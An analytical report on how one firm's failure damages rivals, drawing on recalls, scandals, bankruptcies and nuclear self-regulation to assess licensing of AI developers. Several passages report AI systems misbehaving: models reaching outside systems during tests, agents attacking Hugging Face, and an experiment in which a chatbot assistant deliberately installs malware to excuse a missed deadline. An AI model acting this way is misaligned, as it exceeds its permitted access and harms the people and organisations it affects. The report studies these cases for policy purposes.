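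The damage from ordinary recalls also spreads between carmakers. *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (American Marketing Association, 2017) summarizes a study in which a 1% increase in people's concerns about a rival's model cost a carmaker $3.8 million in sales revenue a month. The damage was most likely when dominant brands were involved or when the two brands came from the same country.

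### Lead paint in toys

Toy recalls in the United States rose from 38 in 2006 to 82 in 2007. Lead was the reason for 52% of them, up from 13% over the previous three years, and 95% involved toys from China. A parent may notice that a toy has small parts a child could choke on, but only a laboratory test reveals lead in the paint.

Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 through 2007, concentrating on the Christmas season, when families buy about half of the year's toys. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer units at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. The recalled toys themselves can't explain this drop, because other companies made them and 78% were no longer selling when they were recalled. Parents seem to have treated the recalls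 as evidence about toys in general.

A manufacturer's sales were also about 30% lower in the categories where it had a recall, other things being equal. Its other kinds of toys did no worse than average. Many parents may not have known, for instance, that Fisher-Price belongs to Mattel, and so couldn't have avoided all of Mattel's toys even if they wanted to. The final version of the study, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), again reports large losses across the industry and no spread to a recalling manufacturer's dissimilar toys.

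The toy recalls test whether a failure does more harm to other firms when people take it as information about a common practice. Most toy companies manufactured in China, so a recall at one gave people information about the others' toys. In an October 2007 poll, 45% of American adults said they would avoid Chinese toys and 33% said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas.

Because the recalls affected the whole industry, Freedman and colleagues mostly had to compare 2007 with earlier years, which is a weak comparison. They note that book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%, so a general fall in spending is an unlikely explanation. But in a government survey of household budgets, average spending on toys, games and similar items in the last quarter of the year rose from $122 in 2006 to $168 in 2007 among households that had children and were headed by a college graduate.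 The survey covers more than toys, so it doesn't contradict the fall in the number of toys sold. Families may also have bought fewer toys and paid more for each, perhaps because they thought expensive ones were safer. If so, the 25% figure overstates how much money the innocent manufacturers lost, and some of them may have gained.

All the manufacturers faced new rules, whatever had happened to their sales. In 2008, Congress passed a law that cut the permitted level of lead in surface paint from 600 parts per million to 90, and even companies whose paint had always met the old limit had to comply.

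### Chinese milk and the inspectors

In 2008 several Chinese dairy companies turned out to have sold milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk appear to have more protein. The government then inspected many companies and published the results. This left three groups of exporters: those that had sold contaminated milk, those the inspectors had cleared, and those they hadn't examined. If official clearance protects a company, the cleared exporters should have lost less than the unexamined ones.

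*Collective Reputation in Trade: Evidence from the Chinese Dairy Industry* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) found that export revenue at companies with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the national trend for industry. Revenue at uncontaminated companies fell 64% as much, which implies a drop of roughly 54%. Companies that inspectors had cleared did no better than companies that had never been inspected.

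Of the cases here, this one comes closest to testing whether an official certificate protects its holder, and the result is discouraging. Foreign buyers may not have known which companies had passed, or they may have known and still distrusted the inspectors, who worked for a government that had failed to prevent the scandal. Or importing countries may have kept out all Chinese milk, in which case no certificate could have helped. An AI licensor could solve the first problem with publicity and the second by bringing in examiners who had no part in the original approval, but it could do little about a foreign ban.

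The finding can't establish that clearance is useless, because it comes from one case and its explanation is uncertain. Inspectors may have examined companies that already looked riskier than the rest, and clearance may have limited losses that would otherwise have been worse. The summary of the published version, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), still reports sizable harm to uncontaminated companies but no longer mentions the comparison between cleared and unexamined ones.

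Other information did seem to help companies whose products were not contaminated. They suffered less in countries where people knew more about who was involved in the scandal. New exporters suffered more than established ones, presumably because buyers had less of a record to judge them by. Both results fit the idea that separate, credible proof of quality protects a company.

### Guilt by resemblance

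In Sweden, customers punished companies for misconduct that had little to do with what they were buying, whereas buyers of toys and milk had reason to worry about the products themselves.

The insurer Skandia went through a series of scandals in the early 2000s. In one, the press revealed that close relatives of its top managers had rented apartments at very low prices. Skandia also owned a mutual fund company. That company had done nothing wrong, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Skandia scandal*, an account by the management scholar Henrich Greve, but customers still withdrew their money from its funds.

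Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009), in *Undeserved Loss*, studied how the withdrawals spread among fund companies between 2000 and 2004. Other insurers' funds also lost customers, as did funds with similar characteristics. The effect was greatest at the companies most like Skandia and at those that owned real estate, the subject of the apartment scandal. The study compared these companies with ones that resembled Skandia less, so it tests similarity more directly than the work on toys does.

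The Swedish case also raises doubts about how carefully people judge what one company's failure implies about others. A cheap apartment for an executive's daughter is weak evidence of how well a different company invests pensions. The researchers found no evidence that funds with large withdrawals earned lower returns, and some customers who left at the worst of the publicity missed a period of above-average returns, as INSEAD Knowledge reports. The apartments also gave customers little reason to suspect other insurers' funds of dishonesty. The case suggests that even embezzlement by one AI developer's finance director might lead some customers to leave other developers.

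Publicity prolonged the damage. Greve reports in *The Skandia scandal* that each press mention of the affair led customers to withdraw more money, and that Skandia took three years to recover.

Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments on how a scandal at one brand affects what people believe about others. A scandal was more likely to affect beliefs about other brands when the offending brand was typical of its product category. A competitor's denial helped if people already suspected the competitor, but otherwise it could backfire by suggesting a connection they hadn't made. The experiments measured beliefs, and people may buy a product despite their doubts, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, apologetic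 advertising by the company at fault may also draw more attention to the crisis.

Most people probably think of ChatGPT as a typical chatbot, so an accident involving it could damage other developers more than the same accident at a little-known company. Those developers would have to decide whether to issue a statement about their own safety before they knew whether anyone doubted it. They could avoid this by regularly publishing test results, which would then already be available when a rival failed.

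### Bankruptcies that help competitors

The best-known evidence that rivals can gain comes from bankruptcies. In *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, Lang and Stulz (1992) measured how competitors' share prices changed when American companies announced bankruptcy between 1970 and 1989. On average, however, competitors lost 1% of their value.

The bankrupt company's shares fell by 21.7% on average, according to *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023). Competitors' shares fell by a smaller percentage in the same research, but competitors can be worth far more in total. If a bankrupt company had been worth $1 billion and its competitors $30 billion altogether, the company's shareholders would have lost $217 million, and a 1% fall would have lost its competitors' shareholders $300 million.

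The average also combines industries where competitors lost with industries where they gained. Lang and Stulz found bigger losses in industries with a lot of debt and in industries where share prices usually moved together. Investors already treated companies in those industries as similar, so this result is consistent with the German and Swedish evidence. In concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, competitors with little debt gained because they could expect to take over many of the bankrupt company's customers.

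Later studies of other markets have mostly had similar results. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that lenders charged companies more in the two years surrounding a competitor's bankruptcy filing. The increase was larger in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and smaller in concentrated industries. The larger increase during waves is consistent with repeated failures doing more damage than isolated ones, although a recession could cause both the bankruptcies and the higher interest rates.

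Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, compared airlines with railroads. Surviving airlines' shares rose when an airline went bankrupt, but surviving railroads' shares fell when a railroad did. They attribute the difference to the structure of the two markets and doubt that contagion is a good general explanation. An airline's passengers can often book with another airline on the same route, whereas railroads pass freight to one another and may lose business when a connecting line fails.

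Like the industries where competitors gained, frontier AI has few companies, and its customers can often switch quickly. But the debt condition could work against competitors. If customers lost interest in AI, Anthropic's reported computing commitments, most of which it can't cancel, would strain the company much as debt would. A fall in demand that a company with few such commitments could survive might ruin a developer with fixed bills of that size.

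A bankruptcy also differs from an accident because a bankrupt company may close, forcing its customers to go elsewhere, whereas a developer that causes an accident may keep operating and keep most of its customers. Investors usually react much less to failures that leave a company operating. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers* lists studies in which companies' share prices fell by between 0.36% and 0.69% after product recalls, and by 0.29% and 0.78% in two studies of data breaches. If a data breach lowers a company's share price so little, its competitors have few customers to gain from it and probably little trust to lose. However, these averages come mostly from ordinary incidents and may not apply to a disaster that killed people.

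### When the assessor loses its reputation

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in a fraud in late 2001. On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that employees had destroyed documents from its audit of Enron. Investors might now doubt Andersen's audits of other companies, even those that had never dealt with Enron.

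In *Shredded Reputation* (2002), Chaney and Philipich tracked the share prices of Andersen's other clients over the next three days. Prices fell by about 2%, or $37.1 million for the average client, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). Shares in clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell by about 4%. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lowered their opinion of Andersen's audits. The larger fall in Houston seemed to fit this conclusion, since investors had most reason to distrust the people who had worked on Enron's accounts.

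Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attributed the worse returns of Andersen's clients, and the gap between its Houston office and the others, to two simpler causes. The price of oil dropped sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients came from a different mix of industries than those of the other large auditors.

Andersen's Houston clients could have lost more value than its other clients if more of them were oil companies. Suppose, for illustration, that oil companies make up 40% of an auditor's clients in Houston and 10% elsewhere. If oil companies' shares fall by 6% and no other shares move, the Houston clients lose 2.4% on average and the others 0.6%, even if investors ignore the auditor. A fair test would therefore compare each Andersen client with a company in the same industry that used another auditor.

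Because of this objection, the 2% and 4% figures can't be taken as the damage done by a discredited assessor, but the objection doesn't show that an assessor's reputation is worthless. Andersen lost its own business after it was indicted on March 14, 2002. *Information uncertainty and auditor reputation* (Autore, Billingsley and Schneller, 2009) describes the indictment as the event that sealed its fate. Andersen's clients could hire another auditor, which would have limited how long any damage to them lasted.

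The structure of an AI scheme would determine how many developers a similar failure affected. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's disgrace would directly affect only its few clients, which could hire another verifier. Every developer would depend on Thomas's single organization, so its disgrace would affect them all at once, and none could leave.

### Chemical plants after Bhopal

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Several years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices for its members. Barnett and King used these events to study whether an industry program can reduce the harm that one company's accident does to other companies.

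The study examined how accidents at one American chemical company affected the share prices of the others between 1980 and 2000. The harm to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after the program began. The increase suggests that a disaster makes investors read more into later, smaller accidents. The decrease is some of the only evidence that companies can act together to limit shared damage.

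The comparison was mainly between periods, so other changes during the 1990s, such as fading memories of Bhopal and stricter government rules, might have contributed. A fall in shared harm also doesn't prove that plants became safer, because a program can reassure investors without preventing accidents. Separate evidence addresses whether Responsible Care improved its members' conduct.

The chemical and dairy results differ on the value of outside assurance. Timing may explain the difference. Chemical companies set up a continuing program that investors could watch for years before the next bad accident, whereas Chinese inspectors cleared dairy companies during a crisis. An AI licensor might therefore have more success if it built a record before the first serious failure, but no study has tested this directly.

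### How much of this applies to a license

Few of these studies isolate the effect of a license. Most of the groups they examine share a nationality, a product or a line of business. Auditors and insurers need permission to operate, but their competitors do too, so there are no unlicensed companies to compare them with. A clean test would need two similar groups of companies, only one of them licensed, and a failure at a licensed company. If trust in the other licensed companies fell further than trust in the unlicensed ones, the license would be the likely reason.

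Airlines come closest to what supporters of AI licensing hope for. U.S. airlines need a federal certificate, and most passengers trust it enough to board without asking about maintenance. Freedman and colleagues cite research from 1988 that found crashes had little or no effect on demand for flights. A trusted license could explain this, but so could passengers' lack of alternatives on long journeys, or decades of experience with a technology that people understood fairly well.

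The table lists the conditions in these studies, the direction of the effect on other firms, and how far the evidence supports each one.

| Condition | Effect on other firms | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share a label that buyers recognize | More harm | Bachmann and colleagues; *Categories as Bulkheads*; Jonsson and colleagues | Fairly strong, though two of the three studies concern one scandal |
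| The failure points to a common practice | More harm | Freedman and colleagues | Moderate, because no toy maker was clearly unaffected |
| The failed company is typical of its category | More harm | Roehm and Tybout | Limited to experiments on beliefs |
| Buyers know who was responsible | Less harm | Bai and colleagues | Moderate, from one industry |
| Officials clear a company during the crisis | No protection found | Bai and colleagues | Weak to moderate, with several possible explanations |
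| The industry has few companies and little debt | Possible gain | Lang and Stulz; Cheng and McDonald | Good for bankruptcies, uncertain for accidents |
| The assessor itself loses its reputation | Harm to its clients | Chaney and Philipich | Disputed by Nelson and colleagues |
| Companies set up a joint safety program | Less harm | Barnett and King | Moderate, from one industry before and after |

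## When the damage is shared: evidence from AI

Buyers who turned against German cars after Volkswagen's scandal knew that BMW was a different company. But when an AI system fails, people may blame the technology and hardly think about who made it, so one developer's failure could hurt the others even if they shared no license.

### One bad assistant

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether people judge all AIs by the behavior of one. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, whose department had an important deadline. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers' work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things.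 In the second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant, this time named Ezal, and answered questions about AIs or humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | Average after a neutral act | Average after an immoral act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

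In the first experiment, suspicion spread to other chatbots and to other human assistants, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The difference was clear in the second experiment, where one AI's misconduct made people more suspicious of AIs in general, but one person's misconduct didn't affect their view of humanity. This difference was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings not explained by the experiment's other factors. Even after reading about the misconduct, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

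Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see humans as varied and AIs as largely alike, but they didn't test this explanation. Their stories were also about an invented assistant, so participants had no particular company to blame. The results show that one AI's behavior can affect opinions of AI in general, but not that a failure at OpenAI would hurt Google.

### From one state's algorithm to another's

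*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, mostly about mistakes in government services, with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read that Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

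If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. For the largest effect in the main experiments, the figure would be about 68%. People with a computing background reacted in much the same way, and in another experiment, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference.

Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how far the failure lowered expectations. Some participants may have distrusted algorithms from the start, though another experiment makes that explanation less likely. When participants learned that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common, the average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This information should not have changed the ratings if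 participants simply disliked algorithms in general. They had apparently assumed that the algorithms were alike, and a shared license could encourage the same assumption about AI developers.

Ratings also improved when a person would make the final decision in the second state. This is weaker evidence about shared blame, because the second algorithm would then have a safeguard that the first one lacked.

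Only one of the experiments compared companies as well as systems. Among 299 participants, the average expectation of another failure was 5.14 when both cases involved algorithms, 4.46 when both involved people and 4.21 when both involved brands. Participants mostly blamed people for the brand's mistake. An accident at an AI developer is a failure of both an algorithm and a brand, so the damage to rivals may depend on how the accident is described. People should become more suspicious of other developers after a story about "AI" escaping control than after one about a company's lax security.

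In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, and again people generalized more from an AI's error than from a similar human error. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that AI systems are all alike. Developers could protect themselves by showing what they had fixed if Dai and colleagues are right, but if Longoni and colleagues are, it would help more to show how their systems differ from the one that failed.

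Distrust may also affect what people use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In one of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, parents who read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply for family benefits than parents who read about a person's mistakes. But a family can apply only to its own state, while someone who stops trusting one chatbot can try another.

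### Cruise and Waymo

In the robotaxi industry, two AI companies held similar permits and one of them failed. Cruise, then owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, both needed California's permission to carry passengers without a driver.

Americans already distrusted driverless cars in April 2023, according to *Cruise says its autonomous vehicles can save thousands of lives* (Barrett, 2023). San Francisco's fire department had complaints about both Cruise and Waymo. *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that in one month a Cruise car drove into wet concrete and a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning vehicle. The fire chief thought driverless taxis in general weren't ready.

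On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month. Waymo kept its permits, won approval to expand in March 2024 and was providing more than 200,000 paid rides a week by early 2025. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) had described the company as GM's $10 billion bet.

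The accident's effect on public trust is harder to assess because trust was already low. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) describes the whole industry as struggling to win acceptance in November 2023, and safety experts criticized the studies that both companies had published in their own defense. Some of that struggle would have happened without the accident.

Cruise's conduct gave officials a reason to treat it separately from Waymo. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS (2024), a center for internet law, Cruise mentioned the dragging in a 30-day report to federal regulators only after GM urged it to. Regulators can learn little about a company's cars from its rival's lack of candor. If the accident had exposed a flaw in a sensor that both companies used, Waymo might have lost its permits too.

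The permits may also have helped Waymo, because California could take Cruise off the road and leave Waymo alone. Without that power, officials might have had to choose between doing nothing and restricting every driverless taxi. A license for AI developers could limit shared damage in the same way. But one case is weak evidence, and Waymo might have grown even faster without Cruise's accident.

### Several developers and one contractor

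In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Because each firm had its own failure, it is hard to measure how much the others' failures damaged it. If people trusted Google less afterward, they might have been blaming it for OpenAI's failure or for its own.

Two of the cases involved the same testing contractor. Unrelated failures at two developers suggest an industry-wide problem, while one contractor's mistake may suggest only that the contractor was bad. In the earlier invented example of a well-trusted license, a second, independent failure cut observers' confidence from 91% to 50%. If a contractor's error made the second failure certain once the first had happened, observers would learn nothing new from the second, and their confidence would stay at 91%. The developers would still share some of the blame, since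 both relied on the contractor and neither prevented the incident.

A licensing scheme could create more of these common causes. If a regulator approved only two or three testers, an error by one might affect half the industry, and the public would see several licensed developers fail at once.

### Low trust before the incidents

Americans had a poor opinion of AI before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet* cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which 26% of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Concern had been growing for years before the incidents of 2026. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites Pew Research Center findings that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023.

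In May, the consulting firm Veleonis and a polling company surveyed 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. Voters distinguished between companies, and Google's older products probably helped it, but that goodwill barely extended to AI. Only 10% chose Google as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, the highest share for any company, while 59% chose none of the eight or weren't sure.

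The polls published after the attack were also bad for the industry. In an August poll, more than three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). In the May poll, Amodei had been less unpopular than Altman, with a rating 33 points below even, while Altman's was 51 points below. The change could be due to differences between the polls rather than to Anthropic's own incidents, because the May poll asked registered voters of all ages for their general opinion and the August poll asked young people about trust.

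Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that the public treats AI as a single category, so a prominent failure at one developer counts against all of them. Amodei instead attributes the public's view of AI to a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). It is in his interest to place much of the blame outside his own company, but his explanation does fit the low ratings from before July. The same article reports that more than two-thirds of young people also distrusted the heads of Google's parent company, Nvidia and the data company Palantir.

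### Customers who keep using what they distrust

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. A customer who lost confidence in one developer would therefore often have an account with another, which makes rivals more likely to gain from a failure.

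These users also viewed the companies differently from the general public. Among those who ranked both assistants in a comparison, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. A month earlier, voters had viewed Anthropic negatively and Google positively. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. She concludes that trust comes from experience, but people who already trusted Claude may also have been more likely to try it.

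Customers and the public are different groups. In the Veleonis poll, 60% of voters rarely or never used AI tools. These voters can't punish a developer by canceling a subscription, but they can vote for a candidate who promises to regulate it.

Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from using a product either. ACS's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reports that 10.5 million of Australia's 13.6 million AI users use ChatGPT, although OpenAI had become one of the country's 20 least trusted companies. Only 4% of respondents to a government privacy survey thought AI companies deserved their trust. The head of Roy Morgan, the polling firm that ranks the companies, thinks distrust mainly makes a company more vulnerable when a good alternative appears.

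The American and Australian surveys took place before the July attack, so they can't show whether customers left afterward. They show that trust can be very low while use remains high. Businesses may react more strongly than individuals. A bank's security department, for example, might cancel a contract over an incident that someone using a chatbot for recipes would ignore. Only 28% of people with a paid Microsoft Copilot plan pay for it themselves, and the rest get it through an employer or school.

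### Rules for every developer

The clearest sign of shared damage in 2026 comes from Congress, where two bills would affect even companies whose agents had attacked nobody. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Their bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways to detect and control AI agents, and guidelines for how organizations should track them. The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would require every developer of advanced systems to be able to shut them down.

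Some industry-wide federal actions were not responses to the attack. The FRONTIER Act also dates from July, but its sponsors had already circulated a draft. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In June, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, within weeks of ordering Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic's trouble may have spread to OpenAI, or officials may simply have worried about both models.

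Lawmakers usually write rules for a whole category of companies, while officials who control permits can act against one company at a time. This difference may matter as much as how carefully each group assigns blame.

Public fear can also push a government to restrict companies that had no accident. IPS Journal gives the example of Germany, which shut down all its nuclear power plants after the 2011 disaster at a Japanese company's plant in Fukushima increased opposition to nuclear power. Nothing similar has happened in AI. President Trump dismissed calls in September for strict regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing, and Congress hasn't passed any of these bills.

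The available evidence is consistent with shared damage appearing more in politics than in sales. But the political damage so far consists mostly of proposals, and there is little evidence about sales after July. A more serious failure could also change customers' behavior. If a model had just shut down a city's hospitals, few people there would keep using the same kind of model, even for everyday tasks such as planning dinner.

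### No developer license to lose

None of the AI companies in the 2026 incidents held a developer license, so their experience can't show whether a license would have made the damage spread further. It might have, because people in the experiments generalized more when they believed that systems were alike. But the Cruise case suggests that a license might instead have limited the spread, because a regulator that can suspend one company has less need to restrict them all.

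Researchers could test both possibilities in an experiment before any licensing law exists. They could tell half of the participants that two developers hold the same government license, tell all of them about an accident at one developer, and compare how much trust each half loses in the other developer. They could also tell some participants that the regulator had suspended the first developer's license, to test whether quick punishment protects the developer that did nothing wrong.

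## Whether a shared reputation makes firms police one another

A developer that suffers when its rivals have accidents could inspect those rivals or help hide their lapses. In the United States, nuclear companies built a respected system of mutual inspection, while chemical companies ran a safety program for years without requiring outside inspectors.

### Hostages of each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners of other American reactors faced a hostile public and stricter regulators, although their own plants hadn't failed. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains their motive, drawing on *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The companies shared a reputation that any one of them could ruin,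 so each had to worry about how the others ran their plants. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers face the same problem.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experts from other power companies, who take good ideas back to their own plants. About 13,000 of them had taken part by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade and presents the findings to the company's chief executive in person, so a plant manager can't hide a bad report from the chief executive.

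The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a reactor, so it relies mostly on pressure from other companies. Its board consists entirely of nuclear executives. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed specific problems. Insurance adds to the pressure. Only INPO members can buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, and INPO's grade for a plant affects the owner's premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, can step in when this pressure fails.

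Jim Ellis, then the head of INPO, told a federal commission in 2010 that a typical reactor produced 91% of its maximum output, up from about 63% in the 1980s. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but these figures can't show how much, because every plant belonged to INPO and there was no comparison group. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and a plant earns more money when it runs without interruption.

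### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, it gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down one of the plant's two reactors; the other was already shut down for refueling, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that night-shift operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months.

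INPO had been warning Philadelphia Electric for more than two years. Austin (1988), a letter from one of the company's executives to the NRC, encloses INPO's own account of the case. INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later they put the plant in the lowest category. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and met both executives privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. At the next inspection, INPO's inspectors found some improvement and moved the plant up one category.

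Six engineers from General Electric finally exposed the sleeping. The company had placed them on the shifts in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers complained to management, got nowhere and went to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors had recognized that the plant was badly run but couldn't make its owner change. The NRC did little better at first. It criticized the company's management in June 1986, and its chairman raised his concerns privately with the chief executive that November. But it closed the plant only after the engineers came forward. Scheduled inspections are also unlikely to catch staff sleeping during night shifts.

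INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's directors that its recovery plan wouldn't last, because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation until Pate insisted. At least one person interviewed said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights. Pate wrote to the directors again in January 1988, blaming headquarters and asking the company to give copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC.

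Trout, citing Rees, says INPO forced out a nuclear company's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC, apparently referring to this case. Pate's letter was an open request, not a leak, though he may also have talked to officials privately. Either way, his criticism mattered more because the NRC could keep the plant closed. The agency proposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It let the plant reopen in 1989, after the company reported radical changes (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

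### What AI developers could copy

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations to industry groups and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary programs can apply developers' own expertise and money to new risks, and they want to do this without burdening companies excessively. But they chose industries in which industry groups had been key to improving safety, so their cases are better evidence of how a good program works than of how often one succeeds. Airlines and nuclear companies also need government permission to operate, so their voluntary programs run alongside compulsory ones.

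The same federal commission, which was investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, it saw three similarities between the industries: their reputations depend on their worst members, their companies can't operate without the government's permission, and their engineers know more than officials do. AI developers clearly know more than officials, and they share a reputation, at least in politics, but they don't yet need the government's permission to operate. Licensing would change that. The most hopeful argument for it here is that developers might start inspecting one another if they could all lose their freedom to operate after one disaster.

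The oil industry already had a body that wrote safety standards, the American Petroleum Institute, but it also lobbied for oil companies. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the commission's finding that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. Federal officials relied on those standards, so the government's rules were weak too. Ellis told the commission that INPO can't act as an advocate for nuclear power. AI developers would do well to keep safety standards separate from lobbying too, because a lobbyist who wants every member's support will avoid rules that some members would fail.

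Companies may also improve only what outsiders can easily count. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, recounts that BP, which operated the Deepwater Horizon well, claimed to have cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999. During that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had focused on workers' personal injuries and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. An AI developer worried about the industry's image could similarly spend heavily on preventing offensive answers, which users share online, and too little on protecting its model's weights.

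### Chemical companies without penalties

American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care program after the Bhopal disaster. Members at first assessed their own progress, and the program had no explicit penalties for those that did little.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that the program made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Barnett and King found that the program reduced the damage one firm's accident did to others. Given these emissions results, it may have done so only by reassuring investors.

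The comparison has limits. Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected their emissions. A program might also reduce emissions without reducing explosions and poisonous leaks, or the reverse.

In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors, so a company could no longer join, do nothing and vouch for itself. But these auditors check whether a company has procedures and follows them, which doesn't guarantee lower emissions. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether certification helped.

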